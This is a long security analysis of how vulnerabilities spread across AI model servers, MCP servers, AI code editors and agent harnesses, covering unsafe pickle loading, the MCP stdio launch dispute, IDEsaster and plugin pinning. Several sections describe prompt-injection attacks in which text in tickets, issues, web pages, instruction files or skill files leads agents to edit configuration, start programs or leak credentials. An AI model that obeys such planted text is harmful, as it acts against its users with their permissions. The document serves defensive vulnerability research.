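Oligo Security first noticed the combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* describes a second network server that Llama Stack ran, besides its main interface, for messages between its own processes. The server received them with recv_pyobj, a two-line pyzmq function that takes a message and unpickles it. A pyzmq maintainer agreed that the function was safe only with trusted sources, but said that Meta had chosen to use it on an open socket. Oligo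 Security reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix on 10 October.

The researchers then looked for the same combination in other model-serving programs. They found it in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source projects, and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. The evidence of copying varies a good deal among them.

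| Program | Evidence of copying | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | None; the pattern was merely noticed here first | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | Source of SGLang's file | CVE-2025-30165 | Old engine unrepaired, off by default since 0.8.0 |
| SGLang | File header reads "Adapted from vLLM" | None listed in November 2025 | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Oligo Security reports logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed in 25.6 |
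| TensorRT-LLM | Similarity only | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in 0.18.2 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Similarity only | None | Unpatched in November 2025 |

Only SGLang's file has a header stating its origin. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) links to the relevant vLLM file, shm_broadcast.py, so anyone can compare a suspected copy with it. Oligo Security says Modular borrowed code too, but doesn't name a file. That may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a header.

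Oligo Security describes nearly identical patterns in TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve but names no copied file. The Hacker News called the Llama Stack flaw the root cause of the whole group. Oligo Security's account doesn't support that claim, because the order in which researchers found the flaws isn't the order in which developers wrote them. Several teams could also plausibly have written the same code independently, since pickle over ZeroMQ takes only a couple of lines, pyzmq supplied a ready-made function for it, and the pyzmq documentation at the time had no prominent warning. To show copying, someone would have to find a useless shared detail that two teams wouldn't both invent.

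The repairs differ too. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular replaced it with msgpack. Both formats carry only data, so messages contain no instructions for the receiver to execute. NVIDIA added HMAC validation, in which sender and receiver share a secret key and the receiver rejects any message without a valid code made from that key. This protection lasts as long as the key stays secret.

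Oligo Security counts vLLM as fixed because a newer engine without the flaw became the default. However, *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because the fix was invasive and few people were likely to use the affected setup. Changing the default engine protected most vLLM users, but it would not have helped a project that had copied only the file, however carefully that project followed vLLM's changes to it.

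Exposure also varied more among the six products than the shared name suggests. According to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025), Modular's flaw affected only installations with one experimental option switched on. GCVE's record of NVIDIA's flaw (2025) describes an attacker with local access to the server. vLLM's flaw affected only deployments spread across several machines.

### What happened to the unfinished repairs

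Sarathi-Serve had no patch or CVE number when Oligo Security published its findings, and nobody seems to have reported a fix since. TensorRT-LLM's original flaw stayed fixed, but Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) lists another unsafe-loading flaw, which has a patch and which only a privileged local user can exploit.

SGLang has had the most trouble. In February 2026 a researcher at Orca Security reported two more places where it loaded pickles from unauthenticated sockets. One was in a module that developers added on 5 November 2025, around the time of the ShadowMQ report, and the other was in code that a different team within the project maintains. Orca Security counted more than 20 pickle-loading calls in the codebase. The maintainers didn't respond to the researchers or to CERT/CC before publication in March, but version 0.5.10 later fixed both flaws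 and a third in a debugging script.

Antiproof later described two more unsafe-loading flaws, which still had no official patch in mid-May. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another, CVE-2026-14890, which also had no patch. By then the maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

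None of these reports links the newer flaws to the file from vLLM, and fully repairing that file would not have fixed any of them. Copying can explain how a flaw entered a project, but developers may continue to write the same flawed pattern themselves. An investigator who confirms that a file was copied should therefore also search the rest of the project for the pattern.

### The SQLite example server

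Agent tooling has its own case, in which code was clearly copied. Anthropic published a set of MCP servers as reference implementations, which are example code that others often copy. One of them connected a model to SQLite, a small database program. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reported in 2025 that this server was open to SQL injection because it inserted input directly into its database commands.

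In an agent tool, the consequences go beyond the database. Trend Micro gives the example of a support agent that reads customers' tickets. A customer's text could alter the SQL command and store a message where the agent would later trust it, so an SQL injection would become a prompt injection. The agent might then use its other tools, such as email, on the customer's behalf. The main fix is again to keep data separate from commands. This works for values but not for table names, so Trend Micro also recommends a fixed list of permitted tables and a rule against running several commands at once.

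Anthropic archived the code on 29 May 2025, making it read-only. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June, and Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope. It planned no patch. The reply is understandable, since the project had clearly labelled the code as an example not meant for production use, but it meant that everyone who had copied the server had to find and fix the flaw themselves.

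Trend Micro reports more than 5,000 forks or copies before the archiving, and no second source appears to have checked that figure. The count is a poor measure of how many people run the flawed server. The SQLite server shared a repository with Anthropic's other examples, and GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, so the total probably includes many people who wanted a different server or never ran any of them. It also leaves out anyone who copied the code without forking the repository. Trend Micro's statement that the flaw now exists inside thousands of agents is an inference from this count.

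Archiving a server doesn't end its use either. Datadog, a software-monitoring company, found an SQL injection flaw in a sibling server, Anthropic's example server for the Postgres database, that let a caller bypass its read-only restriction. According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), Anthropic deprecated the server on 10 July 2025, but in August people and automated systems were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week. In a reversal of the usual problem, a fork had fixed the flaw while the original remained unsafe, so those who kept installing the original by name didn't get the fix.

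### Shared flaws with no sign of copying

The same mistakes kept appearing in 2026 in projects where nobody has shown that code was copied. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that LMCache, a program that speeds up model servers such as vLLM, loaded pickles from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. The flaw was unpatched on 7 October, but nine days later OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed only versions before 0.5.6 as affected. *CVE-2026-76850* concerns the same recv_pyobj call in LMDeploy, another model server. Either could be a copy, but a shared library function is weak evidence by itself. Independent error is even more plausible in LightLLM. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail* describes it as loading pickles that arrive over WebSockets, a different messaging method, so its developers can't simply have pasted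 the ZeroMQ code.

Flaws can also spread through copied deployment examples, which a comparison of program code would miss. LMCache's server accepts only local connections by default, but the project's own example for deployment on several machines opens it to the network. Antiproof points out that SGLang's installation guide likewise used an open network setting in every serving example. An operator who copies such an example can expose a server that was safe by default, and correcting the example later won't change the operator's configuration.

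*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software connected with language models and found mostly familiar weaknesses. Injection was the most common, and unsafe data loading and mishandled file paths were also common. The paper found no weakness unique to such software, so it is not surprising for two projects to share one of these flaws, even if their code has no common ancestor.

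The network company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and found flaws in those for Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba's database service. It attributes them to missing or faulty checks between the server and the system behind it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Sqlite-Mcp package* (2026) records an SQL injection in another developer's SQLite server. That server has the same purpose and vulnerability class as Anthropic's example, but the advisory places the flaw in a function for writing output files and does not link it to Anthropic's code.

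Coding assistants make copied code harder to trace, because a model can reproduce a common example without a header identifying its source. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covered more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. Of the repositories its researchers manually confirmed as vulnerable, 42.6 percent showed signs of AI-written code, compared with an estimated 20 percent or more overall. Because 20 percent is a minimum, the real gap may be smaller.

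It is less clear whether models pick up flaws from the code they are given. *SoK* (2025) gave six models either vulnerable code or a patched version. How often they reproduced the flaw differed by only 1.0 to 5.5 percent, which chance could explain, and about 45 percent of the output was vulnerable whichever version they were given. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reached a different conclusion for agents working inside a project with either secure or insecure neighbouring code. The studies tested different situations, so both may be right. In either case, a model can introduce the same flaw into two products even if they have never shared a file.

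Copying doesn't seem to explain most of the multi-product flaws in agent tools themselves. Wiz found a common mechanism in the six assistants it reported on but no common file, and Mindgard's finding about folder trust in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI is similar. Mindgard reported an unused fingerprint of the approved settings only in Codex, and copied code tends to keep such leftovers. Some of these products are closed source, so outsiders can't rule out shared code completely. Qwen Code is the obvious place to look for a copy of the trust flaw because it began as Gemini CLI. Its commit history would show whether it received Google's approval code, and a test would show whether the flaw is still there.

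## Tracing flaws to a shared protocol or host editor

Agent tools that share no copied code may still follow the same protocol or run in the same editor. In 2025 and 2026 researchers traced dozens of flaws to MCP and dozens more to editors such as Visual Studio Code. In these cases the shared component mostly did what its designers intended, unlike Anthropic's example server, where plainly wrong code allowed SQL injection. An investigator therefore has to decide whether the component caused the flaws or whether many developers misused it in the same way.

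### How a client starts a local server

For the login test, the harness read the ticket through an MCP server. If that server runs on the developer's own machine, the client (the part of the harness that handles MCP) has to start it under the protocol.

The client reads a configuration file entry that names a program and lists its arguments, such as the location of the server's code. The entry may also set environment variables, which often hold access keys. The client passes these values to MCP's official software kit. Cantina's *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* follows them through the Python and TypeScript kits. Both kits store the values in a structure called StdioServerParameters, then use the operating system to start whatever program the entry names. The new process normally has the same access to files and credentials as the client.

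The two programs then exchange text over stdio, the standard input that every process reads from and the standard output that it writes to. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client writes each request to the server's standard input as a single line and reads the replies from its standard output. When the client has finished, it closes the input and waits for the server to exit, or stops it by force. This needs no network port, so strangers can't connect to the server as they could to the open sockets in ShadowMQ.

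The stdio rules don't limit which program an entry may name. The kit can tell whether a program is an MCP server only from how it replies once it is running. If the program is something else, the client gets an error, but the program has already run.

The kit runs the command in a configuration entry regardless of who wrote it. This is harmless when the developer wrote the entry, since they could have typed the same command in a terminal, but it becomes a risk when a product lets an outsider influence the entry. For example, a company's website might let customers build agents and add an MCP server by typing a command into a settings page. The company's machine then runs whatever program the customer chose. A coding assistant that can edit its own configuration file creates a similar risk, because text on a web page might lead the model to add an entry.

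The standard defence against command injection doesn't help here. Ordinarily, a program joins a fixed command to user input, and the attacker includes characters that end the fixed command and begin a new one. Programmers prevent this by passing the program's name and its arguments separately, without using a shell (the software that interprets command lines). The TypeScript kit already does this, but an outsider who supplies the program's name can still choose which program runs.

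### OX Security's findings

The application-security company OX Security published its study of this mechanism in April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the work began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that lets users add their own local server. The researchers noticed that a command ran even when no server started. They first suspected the LangChain adapter that GPT Researcher uses to connect to MCP, but it only passed the values on to Anthropic's original MCP implementation, which acted on them.

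The researchers then looked for other products that let outside input reach the same point. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* notes that each service needed its own analysis because each had connected MCP differently. The researchers ran commands on six live services and made more than 30 disclosures.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the flaws into four families. In the largest, a product's settings accept a command directly. In a smaller family, products filter commands incompletely. In the third, prompt injection can lead a coding assistant to change its configuration file. In the fourth, a product's interface offers only remote servers, but the underlying code still accepts local ones.

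| Product | How outside input reached the command | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Settings | CVE-2025-65720 | None listed |
| LiteLLM | Settings | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | Settings | CVE-2026-30624 | None listed |
| LangBot | Settings | CVE-2026-54449 | None listed |
| Fay | Settings | CVE-2026-30618 | None listed |
| Bisheng | Settings | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched, version not given |
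| Jaaz | Settings | CVE-2026-30616 | None listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Settings | CVE-2026-30617 | None listed |
| Langflow | Settings | CVE-2026-17623 | Fixed in 1.11.0 |
| Upsonic | Incomplete filter | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | Incomplete filter | CVE-2026-40933 | Fixed in 3.1.0 |
| Windsurf | Agent edits the configuration | CVE-2026-30615 | None listed |
| DocsGPT | Option missing from the screen | CVE-2026-26015 | Hosted service patched |
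| Letta | Option missing from the screen | None | Hosted service patched |

"None listed" means that OX Security gave no fixed version, but a maintainer may have released one since. This seems to have happened with Langflow. OX Security reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March. The advisory gives no CVE number. On 31 July, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* announced CVE-2026-17623, a flaw involving the command field in MCP server settings, and a version that fixes it. The bulletin doesn't credit OX Security, but it appears to describe the same flaw.

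The company's documents are also inconsistent in places. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives Jaaz the CVE number that belongs to Bisheng, so its table of ten products contains only nine different numbers. For Flowise, the advisory lists versions above 3.1.0 as affected, apparently with the inequality sign reversed. Anyone who uses such a report to list affected products should check each entry against the vendor's own record.

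The summary replaces the family of missing on-screen options with a different problem, malicious entries in public registries of MCP servers. The researchers submitted a test entry to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the outcome at one registry unexplained. This finding provides little evidence about the launch mechanism, because a user who installs a listed server means to run it and would be just as exposed if the client started it in some other way.

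Coding assistants that use the same protocol also differed. OX Security found the configuration problem in Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but only Windsurf received a CVE number, because only Windsurf let a configuration change take effect without any action by the user. The others required at least one approval, though the user might not know what the change contained. Copilot also displayed an explicit warning. The hazard in all five came from the protocol, but each vendor's decisions determined how well users were protected.

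The advisory lists five earlier CVEs, in products including LibreChat, MCP Inspector and Cursor, that various other researchers had reported as isolated flaws during 2025 and 2026. The OX Security team mostly contributed the connection between them.

### The dispute over responsibility

OX Security argues that developers unknowingly inherit an unsafe default from the official kits, and that one change to the kits would have protected all of these developers. It proposed that the kits either accept only commands the developer has listed in advance, or accept arbitrary commands only after the developer switches on a flag.

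Anthropic declined to change the design. Its position is hard to reconstruct, because VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic explicitly put on record. OX Security gives a fuller version of the position, in which the default is secure and developers are responsible for checking input. ITPro quotes a longer statement from Anthropic to the researchers, which says the behaviour isn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the file change. That reasoning fits a coding assistant that asks before it edits its configuration, but not a website, where the person who approves the entry may be the attacker.

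Other suppliers gave similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic MCP is Execute First, Validate Never* quotes LangChain, which holds the application's author responsible for checking input. FastMCP, a framework for building on MCP, replied that the specification calls for starting a process. Google said the issue was known and no fix was planned soon. Cursor pointed to the approval it requires. flyingpenguin takes the agreement as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat, but the agreement could equally follow from the shared specification, which FastMCP cited. Either way, the five similar replies do not count as independent judgements that the design is safe.

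In the most detailed rebuttal, *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security company ARMO, accepts that the product flaws are real but disputes that MCP is their cause. Developer tools have long run commands from configuration files. Build files contain commands, Visual Studio Code can run a task when a folder opens, and npm, the JavaScript package manager, can run a script when someone installs a package. Jupyter, a programming environment popular with data scientists, has used a file much like an MCP entry since about 2015.

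Hirschberg's best example is Git, which runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as after a developer switches to another version of the code. In 2024, a flaw let a malicious project install its own hook on a developer's machine when the developer copied the project. The flaw received a CVE number and was fixed, and hooks kept working as before. The vulnerability was the route by which a stranger's input reached a feature that runs programs.

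By that standard, the CVE numbers from the MCP study were correctly assigned to LiteLLM, Bisheng and the other products. Nothing in the kit's input shows whether a command came from the developer or a stranger, since both arrive as the same kind of text. Only the product has that information. So calling this "a flaw in the protocol" overstates what OX Security showed.

Precedent doesn't make the design safe, however. Hirschberg also describes Shai-Hulud, a worm that used npm's install scripts in late 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg ranks tools by how well they check that the user trusts a configuration. A tool called direnv ranks highest because it stores a fingerprint of the approved file and asks again after any edit, much as Mindgard recommended for project settings. MCP ranks in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server.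 The comparison works best for files on a developer's own machine, and the ranking doesn't cover the websites in the study, where a stranger could add a server to someone else's machine.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the number of separate teams that made the same mistake. At least thirteen products have CVE numbers for it, not counting the five earlier reports. If an interface is easy to misuse, it is a plausible contributor even when different teams wrote the flawed code. But OX Security hasn't said how many products it examined and found safe, so we don't know how easy this one is to misuse. Thirteen failures among 20 products would be strong evidence against the interface, while the same number among several thousand might reflect ordinary carelessness.

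The proposed changes would probably not have prevented all of these flaws. A flag that is off by default would probably have helped Letta and DocsGPT, which never meant to offer local servers and so had no reason to switch it on. It would have done less for GPT Researcher or Langflow, whose developers deliberately let users enter a command and would have needed to switch it on for that feature. A list of permitted programs can also fail, as it did in Flowise and Upsonic, because some permitted programs can start others. IBM's bulletin records further incomplete filters in Langflow. VentureBeat gives a version of this point as Anthropic's best technical argument, that filtering would either break the connection or move the problem one layer down.

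Cantina recommends a stricter approach, where the user picks an approved server from a catalogue and the product looks up the whole command, including its arguments. This closes the gap in Flowise's filter, but users can't add their own servers. One small library, described in llmist's *MCP Security*, comes close to what OX Security wanted, with a list of permitted commands and an explicit setting to bypass it. Its documentation describes the list as necessary but not sufficient, because a permitted program can still install malicious code.

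The kits provided a dangerous capability with little warning, and the products made it reachable. Changing the kits would have removed some of the flaws and made others harder to introduce by accident, but it would not have removed them all, contrary to what OX Security's summary suggests.

### What MCP has changed since

Model Context Protocol's original 2024 specification had the client launch the server as a subprocess, and the version of 28 July 2026 keeps that rule. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing that restricts which programs a client may start. The security changes it lists mostly concern how clients prove their identity to remote servers. The project updated the official kits the same day, and its announcement mentions no new limit on local launches either.

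The guidance has changed more than the code. After OX Security's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers, according to ITPro. The Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once the client has started it. Anyone who wants to limit a local server's privileges has to isolate it separately. The maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes, equate stdio with "arbitrary local binary execution".

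One binding rule does address the launch. A client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The rule suits desktop software, but on a website with an open settings page, the attacker would be the one approving the command.

The matter is still open. The security group for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists the isolation of local server processes among the topics it shares with the group responsible for connections. Anthropic can no longer settle the matter alone because it donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

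### Editor features that start programs

The 30-odd vulnerabilities in Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster research come from a closely related problem in code editors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Marzouk found them over six months and that 24 had CVE numbers by December 2025. They affect products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked in every product tested.

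Each chain combined prompt injection with a legitimate feature of the editor. Some editor settings name programs that the editor starts when needed, such as a code formatter or interpreter. Many of these settings are in project files so that colleagues can share them. When only people edited these files, a changed setting normally reflected someone's decision.

An agent can change the same files in the course of ordinary work. Most harnesses treat editing a file and running a command as separate actions and guard commands more closely. But an edit to a file that the editor reads as settings can itself cause something to run, so it can have the same effect as a command that the harness would have asked the user to approve.

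Neither layer looks faulty when examined alone. The editor's developers treated the settings as the user's choice, and the harness's developers treated the edit as text. Marzouk argues that vendors left the underlying editor out of their security analysis because its features had been safe for years. Someone who reviews only the harness code would probably miss the problem for the same reason.

The fix is to treat a file that can start a program like a command, so the agent shows the user any change and asks for approval before making it. Cursor did this for its MCP configuration after one such flaw, according to Cantina. Doing it for every such file is harder. Hirschberg counts six kinds of file that may run commands on a developer's machine when a project opens in Visual Studio Code or soon afterwards. Extensions can add more, so a harness vendor has to keep track of features that other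 companies write.

ARMO and OX Security hold similar views even on this point. Hirschberg agrees that agents have broken the assumption behind all these tools that a person reviews a configuration file before anything acts on it. Windsurf's MCP flaw could appear under either heading, since an agent inside an editor edited the protocol's configuration file.

The products Marzouk covers are built on different editors. Some, such as Cursor and Kiro, derive from Visual Studio Code. Junie works in JetBrains editors, and Zed is its own editor. Products in the Visual Studio Code family share the same settings, so a chain found in one may transfer to the others almost unchanged. JetBrains and Zed have different code. Their inclusion suggests that a shared editor can explain only the overlap within each family, and that the common cause across families is an assumption about who edits files.

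The 24 CVE numbers don't amount to 24 separate mechanisms either. A chain that works in eight products can produce eight numbers.

Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust protects against hostile projects by withholding some features until the user confirms that a folder is safe. Datadog Security Labs points out that this protection ends once the user agrees, and that Cursor, a VS Code fork, turns its restricted mode off by default because it interferes with AI features. A fork can therefore inherit an editor's risks but drop the safeguard against them. Zed has added a similar trust step, along with a setting that trusts every project automatically. These steps help when a developer opens a stranger's code, but they offer little protection against an agent that edits the settings of a project the developer already trusts.

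Forks can also inherit data that made sense only in the original. Visual Studio Code recommends extensions from Microsoft's marketplace, while most forks get theirs from a different registry, Open VSX. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the security company Koi found Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommending extensions that did not exist in Open VSX. Anyone could have registered the missing names and published malicious extensions under them. This is unusually good evidence of a common cause, because four teams working separately probably wouldn't all choose to recommend extensions their users couldn't install. Inheriting Microsoft's list would explain why they all did.

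### Forks that lag behind browser fixes

Host editors can also pass on ordinary bugs. Visual Studio Code runs on Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Electron contains Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. When Chromium's developers fix a flaw, the fix has to pass through Electron and Visual Studio Code before it reaches a fork such as Cursor. A delay at any step leaves users with a flaw whose details may already be public.

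After a serious Chromium flaw, CVE-2025-4609, became public on 11 August 2025, OX Security found that Cursor and Windsurf still lacked the fix. Both used version 1.99.3 of Visual Studio Code when 1.103.2 was current. OX Security measured their browser engines as six major releases behind, while Visual Studio Code itself had kept up. Chromium issues a major release about every four weeks, so the lag was nearly half a year.

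In October, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* counted at least 94 known Chromium vulnerabilities in the two editors and showed that one of them, CVE-2025-7656, could be exploited in their latest versions. The count measures missing fixes, and some of the flaws may concern browser functions that a code editor never uses. But the single demonstrated exploit is enough to show that the old engine was a practical problem.

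Cursor had last updated its engine on 21 March 2025, according to a BleepingComputer article quoted in the Cursor forum thread *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The company dismissed the report because it considered users crashing their own editor out of scope. The researchers replied that the flaw, which may have caused only a crash in the demonstration, could do more serious damage to memory, and that many other flaws remained unpatched.

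The latest public evidence seems to be from the end of that October. KomodoSec (2025) reports that users' screenshots of Cursor 2.0, released on 29 October, still showed older engine builds, about seven months after the last known update. Windsurf had announced newer dependencies earlier in the month. Cursor has since released hundreds of versions, so the 2025 figures may no longer describe it. Users can check the Chromium version of an installed copy in the editor's "About" window.

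Updating the browser engine would not fix IDEsaster, because the features Marzouk used were working correctly. Two flaws that both come from Visual Studio Code can therefore need different repairs, and an investigator should record which editor a product contains and which version.

### Testing products that lack the component

If a component causes a flaw, products without that component should not have the flaw. The browser case fits this prediction. Cursor and Windsurf used an old browser engine and had the flaws, while Visual Studio Code used a recent engine that included the fixes. Agent tools that run in a terminal have no embedded browser to attack. Comparing releases of one product just before and after an engine update can give even better evidence, because most of the product's other code stays the same.

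For MCP, the result depends on how the investigator words the property. Any agent tool can pass or fail "no outsider can set a value that names a program the product will start", whereas "no outsider can add an MCP server" doesn't apply to a product without MCP. Three of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined don't support MCP, so they could serve as controls, though nobody seems to have published such a test. If they failed as often as the others, MCP would explain where the flaw is in each product but not why so many products have it.

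A product may also contain the component without showing it in the interface. Letta and DocsGPT displayed only remote servers as options, so a tester who relied on the interface would have put both in the wrong group. The investigator has to check the code or what the running service accepts.

A shared flaw can come from the protocol's design rather than its official code. Independent developers have written their own kits, such as ExMCP for the programming language Elixir and tower-mcp for Rust, and both start the program that the caller names. If products built on these kits fail in the same way as products built on the official ones, the cause is the protocol's design, and repairing Anthropic's original code would not fix them. When Model Context Protocol's maintainers receive a report about one official kit, they already check the others, because many flaws come from patterns or rules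 that several kits implement in the same way.

An open editor can spoil a comparison that uses terminal tools as controls for IDEsaster. Claude Code and Codex CLI can run in a terminal, but many developers keep Visual Studio Code open on the same project, and it will read any settings file that the terminal tool changes. The terminal tool would then seem to have the flaw although it contains no editor code. The investigator should run the test again on a machine with no editor installed. If the tool still fails, the flaw must come from its harness or its model.

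## Tracing flaws to design choices made separately

Many shared flaws do not come from copied code, protocols or editors. For example, four vendors' agent tools that install plugins all lacked the same check. In such cases the common cause, if there is one, is a decision that several teams made for similar reasons. Each decision rests on an assumption about who can write to a file, a repository or a web page, and the flaw appears when that assumption is false.

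### Project files that the agent reads as instructions

Most harnesses automatically load instruction files from the project, so developers don't have to repeat how to build the software or which tests to run. Firmis' *Codex Plugins* compares two of these files, AGENTS.md in Codex and CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, which do the same job.

The design assumes that anyone who can write such a file is entitled to direct the agent. That is reasonable for a small team working on its own code, but not when a developer opens a stranger's project, accepts a change without reading every file, or runs other software that can write to the file. Firmis warns that a plugin needs to write to AGENTS.md only once to plant instructions, because Codex loads the file in every session. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, mentions a related case from the security company Forever Security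 involving a doctored AGENTS.md in a downloads folder, which usually contains files that other people wrote.

Models often follow such files. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, describes a test by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 malicious skill files (skill files are packaged instructions for particular tasks). The attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 percent on Qwen Code. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, so the gap must come from later changes to the harness or the models.

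A harness can't treat project instruction files purely as data, because their purpose is to instruct. But it can prevent them from granting permissions or approving actions. It can also show the user which files it has loaded and ask for approval again when one changes. Some vendors ship harnesses that don't load project instructions automatically.

### One decision to trust a whole folder

The folder-trust flaw that Mindgard found in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI comes from a similar shortcut. The tools prompt users only once about whether to trust a folder, to spare them repeated prompts. This assumes that the folder's contents will stay much the same, but colleagues' updates and the agent's own edits keep changing them. It also assumes that the user could reasonably have refused.

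Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, disputes that last assumption. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026), Weizman says that "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," so everyone agrees to trust it. If that is right, a user's "yes" is weak evidence that the user examined the folder. Even so, Anthropic and Microsoft both cited this prompt when they declined Forever Security's reports about the browsers in their products.

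Mindgard recommended fingerprinting approved settings, which solves the problem of their contents changing after approval. To make refusal realistic, a vendor would also have to separate permission to read and edit files from permission for the project to start programs. A developer could then refuse the second, more dangerous permission and still get useful work from the agent. OpenAI's objection that frequent prompts tire users is weaker here, because the extra prompt would appear only in projects that try to start a program.

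### Plugins fixed to a version

A plugin adds instructions, tools or scripts to an agent. Red Hat (2026) points out that plugins run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions, and that consenting once, at installation, covers everything the plugin later calls. A safe plugin can also become dangerous if someone else takes control of its repository. The security company AIR Security had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which affected 134,000 agents.

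Marketplaces respond to this danger by pinning each plugin to a commit that reviewers have approved. The marketplace records the commit's identifier, and the harness requests that commit from Git when it installs the plugin. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the commit without checking what they received.

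The tools' developers assumed that Git would deliver exactly the commit they had named. But Git can interpret a request in more than one way, and whoever controls the repository can influence the result enough to supply unreviewed code while the pin still appears intact. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), if automatic updates were on, the new code arrived without any action by the user.

The fix is a short check in the harness. After downloading a plugin, the harness compares the code's identifier with the pinned one and refuses to install the plugin if they differ. A marketplace can't make this comparison because the harness resolves the pin on the user's machine. The marketplace could accept plugins only from hosting services that block part of the problem, but AIR Security notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support. The restriction also wouldn't help Gemini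 CLI, which had a different variant of the flaw.

Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix on 21 September, and Gemini CLI won't get one because Google has discontinued it, as Sakis reports.

AIR Security, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, overstates some of its claims. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but OX Security had published its MCP findings five months earlier. The design was sound, although AIR Security calls the flaw a design error. All four products lacked one comparison, to verify the pin, and adding it doesn't require anyone to give up plugins or pinning. The flaw mattered most to careful users, who had pinned their plugins. Red Hat describes installations with no pin, where the user gets whatever code the repository holds at that moment. The missing comparison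 didn't affect those users, because they had no pin to verify.

### Agents that start on public bug reports

Services such as GitHub Actions run tasks automatically in response to events in a project, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request). Vendors offer ready-made workflows in which an agent reads the issue and sorts it or works on a fix. The agent needs credentials for some of this work. A permission prompt would be useless because no one is there to answer it.

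The design relies on issues only describing problems. But anyone with an account can write an issue on a public project, so an attacker can use a prompt injection in one to make the agent act with the project's credentials.

Two research groups found this weakness in competing products. SecurityV0 (2026) describes "Comment and Control", which the security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers published in April 2026. It affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The vendors handled the reports as product bugs, so none of the three received a CVE number. According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500.

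Elad Meged of Novee Security presented the second study at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own automated workflows. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) explains that those workflows used the default configurations and that one issue from an untrusted account was enough to start the attack. This is good evidence that the defaults were unsafe, because a vendor can't easily blame careless customers when its own engineers ran the same settings.

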